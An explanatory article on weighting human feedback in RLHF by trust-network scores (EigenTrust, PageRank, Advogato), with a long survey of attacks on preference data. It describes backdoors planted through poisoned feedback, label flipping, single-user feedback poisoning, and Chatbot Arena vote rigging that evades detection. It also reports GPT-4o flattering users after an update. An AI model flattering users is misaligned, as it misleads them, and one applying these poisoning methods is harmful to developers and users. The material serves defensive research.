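# Weighting human feedback by trust that spreads through a network, and how such weighting can be manipulated

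## How human preferences train a model and where trust could enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer starts with a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text and can continue almost any passage plausibly. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. A *rater* is anyone, paid or volunteer, whose judgments of model answers are used as training or evaluation data. Ordinary RLHF gives every judgment equal weight.

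A developer could give each rater a *weight*, a number that multiplies the rater's judgments in training, and could base that weight on a *trust network*, a record of who trusts or vouches for whom, and how much. *Trust propagation* computes a person's score from the trust that others place in them, counting trust from people with high scores more heavily. Google's PageRank ranks web pages this way, using links in place of trust, and EigenTrust does the same for members of peer-to-peer networks. Whether this would help an AI model depends on whether trusted people are better judges of its answers, and on how easily someone could fake or buy trust.

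### From a choice to a training signal

A rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle, which rules out ties. Most developers then discard the degree of preference and keep only which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected. The records of these choices are called *preference data*. If both answers contain errors, the rater picks the less bad one, so the chosen answer may still be wrong, but a model can learn from that choice too.

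Raters can only ever compare a tiny fraction of the answers a model might give. To score the rest, the developer trains a *reward model* on the preference data, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects those numbers to choices:

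P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change it.

Training looks for rewards that make the raters' actual choices probable. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

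−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the rejected answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's. Once the reward model fits the data, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, most famously Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and apply a similar loss directly to the probabilities the language model assigns to the two answers.

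### Where a weight enters

A weight w for each comparison i goes in front of the logarithm:

L = −Σ w_i log σ(r(chosen_i) − r(rejected_i))

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. A weight of 0 removes the comparison, and a weight of 2 counts it twice.

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers and three of them prefer A. The loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals the share of the total weight held by the raters who prefer A. With equal weights that share is 3/5, and A scores 0.41 points higher than B. If one of the two dissenters instead has a weight of 4, A's share falls to 3/8 and B scores 0.51 points higher, so one person's weight has reversed which answer the reward model scores higher. A real reward model matches such shares only roughly because it fits many thousands of prompts with the same parameters, and a judgment on one prompt also affects the scores of similar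 answers elsewhere. Many developers lose even the unweighted split because they replace the individual votes with a majority label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that a 3-to-2 result then trains the model exactly as a 5-to-0 result does.

When every comparison has equal weight, raters who submit more comparisons have more influence. A rater who submits 1,100 has eleven times the influence of one who submits 100, though nobody chose this. OpenAI had a similar problem with prompts when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so prompts with long rankings could have dominated the loss. According to Lambert, OpenAI averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs so that every prompt counted equally.

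The same fix works for people. If a rater has a trust score t and has made n comparisons, each comparison gets the weight t/n, so the rater's total weight is always t. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes something similar, multiplying each rater's share of the loss by a reliability score. That score could combine how consistently the rater chooses over time, across different wordings, and when the answers are reordered. This evens out volume only if a rater's share of the loss is an average over their comparisons, because a sum gives more weight to raters who make more of them.

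Weighting by person also has drawbacks. If someone makes only one comparison, it carries their full weight, even if it was a misclick. People also have a reason to cheat by opening more accounts. Someone who spreads 1,000 comparisons over ten accounts gets ten times the influence if every account has equal weight, but gains nothing if every comparison does. *Sybil accounts* are several accounts that one person or organisation secretly runs. Trust propagation is appealing partly because it could keep weights personal without automatically giving each new account a share, since an account that nobody trusts would get little or no weight. *Collusion* differs in that real, separate participants agree to raise one another's standing or to vote together.

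Any scheme of unequal weights concentrates influence, and it helps to have one number for how much. The *effective number of raters* is the number of equally weighted raters that would be as concentrated as the actual weights:

N_eff = (Σ W_k)² / Σ W_k²

Here W_k is the total weight of all of rater k's comparisons. The result ranges from 1, when one rater has all the weight, to the actual number of raters, when all have equal weight. For example, nine raters might make 100 comparisons each and a tenth might make 1,100. If every comparison counts equally, as in ordinary training, the effective number of raters is 4,000,000 / 1,300,000, or about 3.1, so influence is already about as concentrated as it would be among three raters with equal weight.

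If raters make independent errors of the same typical size, a weighted average of their judgments is only as precise as a plain average of N_eff people's judgments. Giving one rater out of a hundred a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1 reduces N_eff to 8.5. These weights would beat equal weighting only if the favoured rater's error variance were less than about a twentieth of everyone else's, which is a lot to expect of anyone's judgment. Milder weights require a much smaller advantage, but a trust score must always identify judges who are better by enough to make up for the lost averaging. The formula also counts ten Sybil accounts run by one person as ten people.

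### Who the raters are now

Lambert writes that most of the human judgments behind the popular models come from professional workforces. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones because the early data is poor.

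Individual companies disclose little about their human feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, quotes Anthropic as saying it uses data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who have opted in, and engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection". The report gives Anthropic no credit for disclosing its main sources of human data or the instructions its raters follow. Some of these workers are specialists. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes about 1,000 software engineers who give feedback for Anthropic's coding tool through the contractor Snorkel AI. Two of them said they earned $280 per task.

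Ordinary users are also raters, sometimes without realizing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Judging by OpenAI's account, the error was in how much weight the clicks as a whole received relative to other signals, and the account does not distinguish between one user's clicks and another's.

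AI models now do much of the judging too. A developer can give a language model the two answers and a set of written principles and ask it to choose. Lambert describes human judgments as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI judgments as consistent but prone to systematic bias. Some research favours sending most comparisons to AI judges and only the hard ones to people. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they divide the work. With AI doing much of the judging, weighting people by trust would affect a smaller part of the training data, but probably the part where raters disagree most and a weight matters most.

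### Filters and reliability scores

Developers already treat raters unequally, mostly by choosing whom to include, which gives each rater a weight of either 0 or 1. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the two standard checks: comparing a rater's answers with "gold" answers written by the designers, and measuring how often raters agree with one another. The best-documented examples of screening date from 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic chose not to filter on agreement and banned only a few workers for very poor work.

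Researchers have worked out finer weights, building on a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true answers and each rater's reliability together. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt it to language models. Each rater has a reliability η, the estimated probability that one of their labels is correct. For each comparison, the model in training supplies its own current probability p that the rater's choice was right, and the method combines the two:

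w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

At the start p is near 0.5, so w is roughly η and depends mainly on the rater's record. Later p has more influence. If the model assigns only a 10% probability to a choice made by a rater with η = 0.8, w is 0.31. The remaining 0.69 goes to the opposite preference, so training mostly reverses the label. Each rater's η is then reset to the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats. In tests on two fairly small models, Cao and colleagues raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, by up to 7 percentage points.

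Huang and colleagues also estimate each rater's reliability, but they scale the loss on each pair by how strongly the reliable raters agree on it. A pair that splits them evenly keeps half its weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for every comparison. This leaves as many unknown weights as data points, and the method can only work if most comparisons are sound. A weight per person is easier to estimate because it draws on all of that person's comparisons.

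All of these methods infer reliability from the preference data themselves, so a rater who notices an error that most others miss looks unreliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a "trust" value for each source of feedback, which can be negative, making the rater's choices count in reverse. The paper acknowledges that the method can learn the inverted goal if systematically opposed raters outnumber the others, and that it can override a minority's valid preferences where people have legitimately different values.

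A trust network would add evidence from outside the comparisons. A rater could have a trust score before judging any answers, and disagreeing with other raters would not by itself lower it. The weak point would shift to the vouching, since people vouch for one another for many reasons that have nothing to do with skill at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Where the proposal comes from

In his 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the mathematics of PageRank to people, an idea he first had around 1997. A person earns moral credit by cooperating with others, and earns more when those others have much credit themselves. The post also credits Rebecca Newberger Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex* with a version closer to weighting raters. In the book, a Google programmer proposes to collect moral judgments from millions of people, along with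 their judgments of each other's judgments, and to rely most on those that the most reliable people endorse.

In 2023, volunteers built *EigenKarma*, a related practical tool that derives a personal trust network from each user's upvotes for use in forums and feeds. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) named Aaronson's post as the inspiration for *EigenBench*, which applies EigenTrust to AI models that judge one another's answers. This brought trust propagation into AI evaluation, but EigenBench weights only the models' judgments, not those of human raters.

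A search of research papers found no developer that reports using trust propagation on its human raters. The search did not cover news or company websites, and companies publish little about how they select and weight raters, so one of them could be using it without saying so.

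## What dishonest raters can do to preference data

Equal weighting protects a model from dishonest raters only while honest ones outvote them. For example, a developer might collect 1,000 honest comparisons of the same two answers, 60% of which favour A. If someone then adds 250 false votes for B, a fifth of the new total, A goes from leading 600 to 400 to trailing 600 to 650. A developer who keeps only the majority label then trains the model to prefer the answer that most honest raters rejected. In a reward model that matches the vote shares exactly, A falls from 0.41 points ahead of B to 0.08 points behind.

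Now suppose the developer can tell which votes are suspect and gives each of them a weight of 0.2. The 250 false votes count as 50, and A leads again, 600 to 450. Any weight below 0.8 would have worked here, because it keeps the false votes' total below the honest lead of 200. The attacker can still reverse the majority by adding more false votes, but at a weight of 0.2 this takes just over 1,000 of them instead of 201.

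The example understates the developer's problem, because 1,000 honest judgments is a lot for one pair. Preference datasets usually spread comparisons over many thousands of prompts, and a pair often has only one judgment. An attacker who picks a subject that nobody else is rating may face no opposing judgments.

### Feedback from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether a single user could change what a chatbot tells everyone else. Their attacker can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write the model's answers or edit the training data directly. The attacker therefore has to get the model to make a false statement some of the time, and reward it only when it does. The developer later trains the model on these clicks along with everyone else's.

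The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them from the attacker. They trained mainly with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. After training, the model chose the attacker's claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

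The attack looks stronger in multiple-choice tests than in open ones, though. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the animal was, the model went back to its original answers, even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, false content appeared in only 16% of open answers. The attack did work on open-ended coding tasks, where the model left out a security check in 60% of cases after training with the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than overwriting what it knows.

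Adding honest data did not help much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and much less on their share of the total. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary feedback concerns other subjects, so it barely counteracts the false claim.

The training method seems to matter a lot. With DPO, the reported figures for the invented claims were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to their KTO results, but they look much weaker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to rate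 the poisoned answers above the alternatives, but the hostility only partly carried over into the new answers they wrote. A possible reason is that DPO rewards the gap between two answers, and that gap can widen without the bad answer becoming likely enough for the model to write it.

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. An obvious one is to give equal weight to each person rather than each judgment. If the other 1,800 examples came from 1,800 different people, the attacker's share of the weight would drop from 10% to about 0.06%. That might well stop an attacker who has one account, but it would not stop one who has 200 accounts.

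### Poisoned comparisons

In most research on poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, the attacker can do more than click a thumbs-up button. They can write new comparisons or change the labels on existing ones, as a dishonest contractor might. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that poisoned human feedback could plant a backdoor, which makes a model abandon its safety training when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. *SAFER* (2025) summarizes two results from 2024 in which small amounts of poisoned data were enough. In one, 0.5% poisoned preference data planted a harmful backdoor through DPO. In the other, attackers manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, and conventional defences failed to stop them. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3% is 300 labels, which one rater could easily supply.

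These percentages are far below the 20% in the example of 1,000 comparisons because these attackers need to change how the model scores only a few answers, and few honest comparisons affect those scores.

Flipping a label is also more efficient than adding a vote, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the same example, 101 flips would reverse the majority, compared with 201 added votes. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calculates the fewest flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Its method can also reduce the number of flips in an existing poisoned dataset without changing the rewards a model learns from it, so earlier experiments may overstate how many flips an attacker needs.

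Some labels are worth more to an attacker than others. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses this for a simplified form of DPO, in which a model's preferences depend linearly on numerical features of the answers. Let v be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, z the model's current margin in favour of the chosen answer, and β a constant that scales the margin. The comparison contributes β(σ(z) − 1)v to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. With the label flipped, it contributes βσ(z)v. The difference is

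βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv

The margin z cancels, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The size of the shift depends only on how different the two answers are, so anyone with the data, including the defender, can calculate it in advance.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, built a defence on this. They rank the comparisons by how much a flip would shift the gradient, then remove the highest-ranked ones or give them low weights, without trying to identify which labels are false. In a stress test, they flipped 30% of 160,000 labels and measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. Ordinary DPO scored 0.155. Removing the high-impact comparisons reduced this to 0.018, and down-weighting them reduced it to 0.064.

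That is close to a best case, because the attack concentrated on the comparisons that the defence discards. Against an attack designed to push the model towards a particular target, the researchers combined their defence with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Adding the defence improved the result only from 0.130 with the penalty alone to 0.118 with removal and 0.123 with down-weighting. The developer must also guess how many labels are false. When few are, the defence can do more harm than the attack, because it also discards honest comparisons.

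These weights don't depend on who made each comparison. If trust scores helped predict who lies, a developer could keep the high-impact comparisons from trusted raters and discount only those from other raters. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but it seems more promising than applying trust evenly across the whole dataset.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula and ranks the models. Although the names are hidden, voters can still favour a model if they recognize its style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions, found that a simple classifier could identify a target model's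 answers with over 95% accuracy.

The researchers then used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target seems to be present. In their table, one-place moves among the top five models took between 163 and 3,125 votes. They write that such a move takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which was true of six of these eight moves. Near the bottom of the ranking, 126 to 259 votes were enough. Because the target comes up rarely, the attacker has to go through many more battles than that, between 10,000 and 196,000 for the top models.

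The effect of a thousand false votes depends on how many votes the target model has and how close its neighbours are, so their share of all 1.7 million votes, less than 0.1%, is misleading. The top model had 14,514 votes, and 557 false ones, about 4% as many, moved it out of first place. Some gaps are even smaller. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes from a set of Arena data made the first and second models trade places.

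*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Bradley-Terry scores all depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can still help the target model, for instance by lowering the one ranked just above it. With 20,000 rigged votes, exploiting every battle raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the target's own battles. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess, the average gain was three to five places. Better guessing would make rigging easier, as offline simulations in *InterPol* (2026) showed. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) extends the problem to image generators.

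*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* estimates that the attack would cost about $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Arena has always had some protection, such as bot detection. Logins and rate limits are most useful together. If a site let each account take part in 100 battles, an attack needing 60,000 battles would require 600 accounts, all of which the attacker would have to pay for.

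Statistical tests worked less well. The Google and Berkeley researchers compared each user's votes with the normal pattern, which exposed attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent. It missed attackers who copied the public ranking in those battles. The researchers' solution was to publish a slightly wrong leaderboard, so that copying it would expose the attacker, but making this more reliable also makes the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues evaded a similar test by casting about 20% of their votes normally, which cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced their gain in rank by less than 15%. They also tested a defence that discards votes for unlikely winners. At the strictest setting, their attack still gained six or seven places, and such a filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model.

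Leaderboard votes are evaluation data, but rigged votes could also affect training. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. The same policy allows a model onto the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes, so a few hundred false votes would be a large share of the total at that point.

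### Attacks outside the laboratory

Everything above comes from experiments on small models or simulations on old votes. None of these papers documents an attack on the preference data of a commercial model. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in 2025 showed that users' clicks can help change a model for everyone, but OpenAI did not blame dishonest users. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena stated that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. A Reddit user has claimed to have rigged Arena votes and made at least $10,000 by betting on the rankings. The operators replied that their protections would have stopped such an attack, and the exchange did not settle who was right.

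Someone with no connection to an AI company could profit from fake votes by betting on the results. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post about automated fraud, describes a betting market on which company will lead Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. Vote fraud is also routine elsewhere. Castle reports that Reddit was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day in July 2026. A month earlier, Spotify had removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song that had briefly topped its daily US chart. By then a betting market had already paid out on the song's position, though nobody has proved that a bettor was behind the streams.

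The lack of confirmed attacks on AI training data is only weak evidence that none have happened. A false rating looks much like an ordinary disagreement, and a company that discovered a campaign of false ratings would have little reason to publicize it. If the company discovered them only after training a model on them, deleting them from the dataset would not remove their effect on that model.

### What a weighting scheme would have to detect

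Disagreement with the majority is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor sign of dishonesty. In the example of 1,000 comparisons, 400 honest raters also preferred B. If the developer gives every vote for B a weight of 0.2, the count becomes 600 to 130. A wins, but the reward model puts it 1.53 points ahead, instead of the 0.41 that the honest votes alone would give. The developer has also cut the weight of two-fifths of the honest raters by 80%, along with that of the attackers.

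Weighting raters by their past accuracy can fail too. Suppose 250 raters each judge 999 other pairs honestly and then lie about this one. Their records are almost perfect, so any weight based on overall reliability will be close to the maximum, and B keeps its false majority. Min and colleagues did something similar, with less effort, when they mixed normal votes with rigged ones.

The 250 false votes, unlike the 400 honest ones, aren't independent, because one person or one agreement is behind all of them. The votes themselves may contain little evidence of this, especially if each account lies only once, so a developer would need to know something about the people casting them. A trust network might supply some of that information, but less when the voters are real people. The Google and Berkeley researchers concede that stopping an attacker who can hire many genuine users is almost infeasible.

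The scheme would also have to be most accurate where honest raters are scarcest. If honest raters favor A by 600 votes to 400, A still wins even if the developer misses 199 false votes against it. On a question about an invented animal, the attacker may be the only rater. A weight of 0.2 would make each training step smaller, but the attacker would still hold 100% of the vote. To block the attack, the developer would have to require a minimum amount of trusted weight before learning from a comparison.

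## How trust spreads through a network of people

EigenTrust, the best-known way to turn a trust network into scores, was designed for file sharing. Around 2000, many people downloaded files directly from strangers' computers, and some of those files were fakes or contained viruses. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving every participant a single score, based on everyone's experiences with them, so that people could choose whom to download from.

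The method assumes that trust carries over from one person to the next. Someone who supplies genuine files is probably honest about who else does. For raters, the assumption is that people who judge answers well also judge other raters well.

### Turning experiences into arrows

Each participant i counts their good and bad experiences with every other participant j and subtracts one from the other:

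s_ij = good_ij − bad_ij

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal rate a model's answers and check samples of one another's work. Each scores the others by counting the judgments that seem sound and subtracting those that seem unsound. Ann finds 8 of Ben's judgments sound and 2 unsound, so she gives Ben a score of 6. She also gives Cal a 6, for 7 sound judgments and 1 unsound. Ben checks one of Ann's judgments and finds it sound, so Ben gives Ann a 1. Cal checks three of Ben's judgments and finds them all sound, but finds only two of Ann's seven sound, so Cal gives Ben a 3 and Ann a −3.

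The next step sets negative numbers to zero and divides each person's trust by its total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Ann now trusts Ben and Cal equally, at 0.5 each. Ben trusts only Ann, and Cal trusts only Ben, so each of those trust values is 1. These numbers are the weights on the arrows of the trust network.

Dividing by the total gives everyone exactly one unit of trust to distribute, so people can't gain influence by claiming enormous trust in their friends. It also loses information. Ben's single good experience with Ann counts as much as a hundred would, since Ben trusts nobody else. Cal's five bad experiences with Ann have the same effect as never having checked Ann's work. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are only relative and don't distinguish a bad experience from no experience.

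The formula would divide by zero for anyone who trusts nobody, so EigenTrust sends that person's trust to the seeds. If Cal trusted nobody, for example, all of Cal's trust would go to Ann, the only seed. In a workforce where few people vouch for anyone, this rule could raise the seeds' scores considerably.

### Passing trust along the arrows

EigenTrust then repeats one calculation until the scores stop changing:

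t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Here t is the list of everyone's scores and C is the table of the arrows c_ij. The ᵀ means the calculation adds up the trust each person receives instead of the trust they give. The list p divides one unit among the seeds, and a is the restart probability. A person's new score is the sum of what others pass on to them, multiplied by 1 − a, plus a fixed amount if they are a seed.

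With a = 0.2 and Ann as the only seed, the three updates are:

Ann = 0.8 × Ben + 0.2

Ben = 0.8 × (0.5 × Ann + Cal)

Cal = 0.8 × 0.5 × Ann

All the trust starts with Ann, and each round uses the scores from the round before.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.272 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
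| 10 | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.188 |
| Final | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.189 |

Ann trusts Ben and Cal equally, but Ben ends up with a much higher trust score than Cal because Cal trusts Ben too. Cal's trust in Ben counts only because Ann trusts Cal.

If the developer uses these scores as weights, the effective number of raters is 2.68 out of 3, so little of the benefit of averaging is lost. The weights can still matter in a close vote. Suppose Ben and Cal prefer one answer and Ann prefers the other. Ben and Cal win with 0.528 of the weight, but a reward model that matches the vote shares puts their answer only 0.11 points ahead, compared with 0.69 points under equal weights.

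The choice of a can reverse that result. At a = 0.5, Ann's score rises to 0.615, and Ann alone outvotes the other two. The result flips at about a = 0.27, even though everyone's judgment and trust stay the same, so a developer would want to check how sensitive the weights are to a before training on them.

### The random walk behind the scores

A random walk gives the same scores. The walker starts at a seed. At each step, the walker follows one of the current person's arrows with probability 0.8, choosing among them in proportion to trust, and jumps back to a seed with probability 0.2. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them in the long run.

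Between jumps, this walker follows four arrows on average. Trust that has travelled along k arrows counts for a(1 − a)^k, which is 0.2 at the seed, 0.16 after one arrow and 0.128 after two. People who are many arrows from any seed get low scores however good they are. Levien (2004) writes in a draft doctoral thesis, *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, that short walks are harder to manipulate, but walks that are too short fail to reach many good people. PageRank's original restart probability of 0.15 gives walks of 5.67 links on average, which Levien thought was probably a good balance for the web.

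The jumps also keep the walker from getting stuck, because they soon return the walker to a seed. Suppose two people trust only each other, and somebody else trusts one of them. Without jumps, a walker who reached this pair would never leave, and the pair would eventually collect all the trust that flowed to them. Kamvar and colleagues introduced the seeds partly to break up groups like this, and simulated attacks by them.

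Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, gives a short proof that the calculation settles. Let t* be the final scores, which by definition the update leaves unchanged. Subtracting the update for the current scores from the update for t* cancels the seed term:

t* − t_new = (1 − a)Cᵀ(t* − t_old)

Each person's outgoing trust adds up to 1, so multiplying by Cᵀ can move errors from one person to another or cancel them, but can't increase their total size. Multiplying by 1 − a then shrinks the total, so when a = 0.2 it falls by at least 20% per round. For the same reason, there is only one possible set of final scores. If there were two, another round would shrink the difference between them by at least 20%, but final scores don't change from round to round, so the difference must be zero.

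This guarantees that after 35 rounds the errors add up to less than 0.001, for a network of any size. Scores in real networks usually settle sooner. In a simulation of 1,000 participants by Kamvar and colleagues, the scores hardly changed after ten rounds. Their file-sharing network had no central computer, so participants had to calculate one another's scores, and several calculated each score in case some lied. A developer with a list of its own raters could calculate the scores itself. According to Gleich, a laptop can handle networks with millions of arrows.

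### Restarting from everyone, or from one observer

PageRank uses nearly the same calculation to give each page in a network of links a score. The walker is an imaginary web surfer who clicks links at random and occasionally jumps to another page. In the standard version, the jump is equally likely to land on any page, so nobody has to choose seeds.

A personalised version uses the same network but restarts the walker at a single page or person, the observer. Its scores show how much trust reaches everyone else from that observer. Gleich explains that frequent restarts keep the walker near the observer, so the scores mostly describe the observer's neighbourhood.

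In the example, changing only the restart point gives these results:

| Where the walk restarts | Ann | Ben | Cal | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.189 | 2.68 |
| Ben | 0.377 | 0.472 | 0.151 | 2.58 |
| Cal | 0.302 | 0.377 | 0.321 | 2.97 |
| Any of the three, equally | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.220 | 2.84 |

Ann ranks first when she is the seed and last when Cal is. With uniform restarts, Ben ranks slightly ahead of the others. The same trust among three people can therefore produce three different rankings, depending on how the restarts are chosen.

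Personal scores suit a news feed, where every reader can have a different ranking. A developer who trains one model needs one set of weights, so someone has to combine the personal scores, for example by averaging them. Ann's average over the three scores is (0.472 + 0.377 + 0.302) / 3 = 0.384, which is also her score with uniform restarts. The two match because, as long as everyone trusts somebody, any weighted average of personal scores equals the result of a single calculation that restarts at each observer with a probability equal to that observer's weight in the average.

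So a developer who averages personal scores unintentionally chooses seeds. An equal average makes everyone a seed, including accounts opened yesterday to gain influence. Levien makes the same objection to PageRank with uniform restarts, since an attacker can create a huge number of pages that link to a favourite one. The developer could avoid combining the rankings by training a separate reward model for each observer, but that would be a different product from a single model shared by all observers.

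### Trust with limited capacity

Flow-based methods treat trust more like water in pipes. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) proposed one for deciding which cryptographic keys to trust. Levien then built a related method into Advogato, a website for free software developers that opened in November 1999. Its members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and only members the method accepted could post articles. According to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*, all the trust came from four users whose names were written into the software.

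Each person has a capacity that depends on how many arrows separate them from the seed. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, reports that the site used 800 for the seed, 200 for people one or two arrows away, 50 for people three arrows away, and so on. Each person the flow reaches keeps one unit and can pass on the rest, up to their capacity minus one. An algorithm then looks for the routing that lets the most people keep a unit, and the site accepts those people.

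If Ann is the seed with a capacity of 3 and the others have a capacity of 1, Ann keeps one unit and sends one each to Ben and Cal, so the method accepts all three. With a capacity of 2, Ann can pass on only one unit, so the method accepts only one of Ben and Cal. Nothing in the network favours either of them, so the algorithm's search order would decide which. This can't happen in PageRank because, as Ruderman points out, two people with identical incoming trust always get identical scores.

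Advogato assigned three levels of trust by running the method once for each level. The run for Masters used only Master certificates, the run for Journeyers also used Journeyer certificates, and the run for Apprentices used all certificates. Each member received the highest level they qualified for.

| Method | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | Good and bad experiences, seeds, restart probability | One score per person, adding up to 1 |
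| PageRank with uniform restarts | Links or vouches, restart probability | One score per person, adding up to 1 |
| Personalised scores | The same network and one observer | A separate set of scores for each observer |
| Advogato | Certificates at three levels, seeds, capacities | Accepted or not, at each level |

Capacities limit the damage from a careless vouch. Someone with a capacity of 50 who certifies a dishonest account can let in at most 49 dishonest accounts, however many the attacker creates. But an attacker can weaken this limit by raising people's capacities. In Ruderman's example, the attacker fools one person with a capacity of 400 and another 400 people with a capacity of 1 each, which should let in at most 399 bad accounts. One of those bad accounts then certifies the other 400 victims. This moves them closer to the seed, which raises their capacities to 25 each and the limit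 to 9,999.

Levien reported that Advogato had over 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling, and called this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. The evidence concerns keeping out troublemakers, which was the purpose of the site's yes-or-no decision. If acceptance alone determined how feedback was weighted in training, every rater would get a weight of 0 or 1, much like the screening that developers already do. The site's three levels could supply graded weights, but someone would have to decide how many Apprentices' ratings equal one Master's, whereas EigenTrust and PageRank produce usable numbers directly.

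### EigenKarma

EigenKarma had no global score. When a reader upvoted a post, the system recorded a little trust in its author, and that trust spread to the people whom the author had upvoted. Each author's profile displayed a score calculated from the visitor's own network, so even a million upvotes from strangers did not raise the author's score for a reader who trusted none of them.

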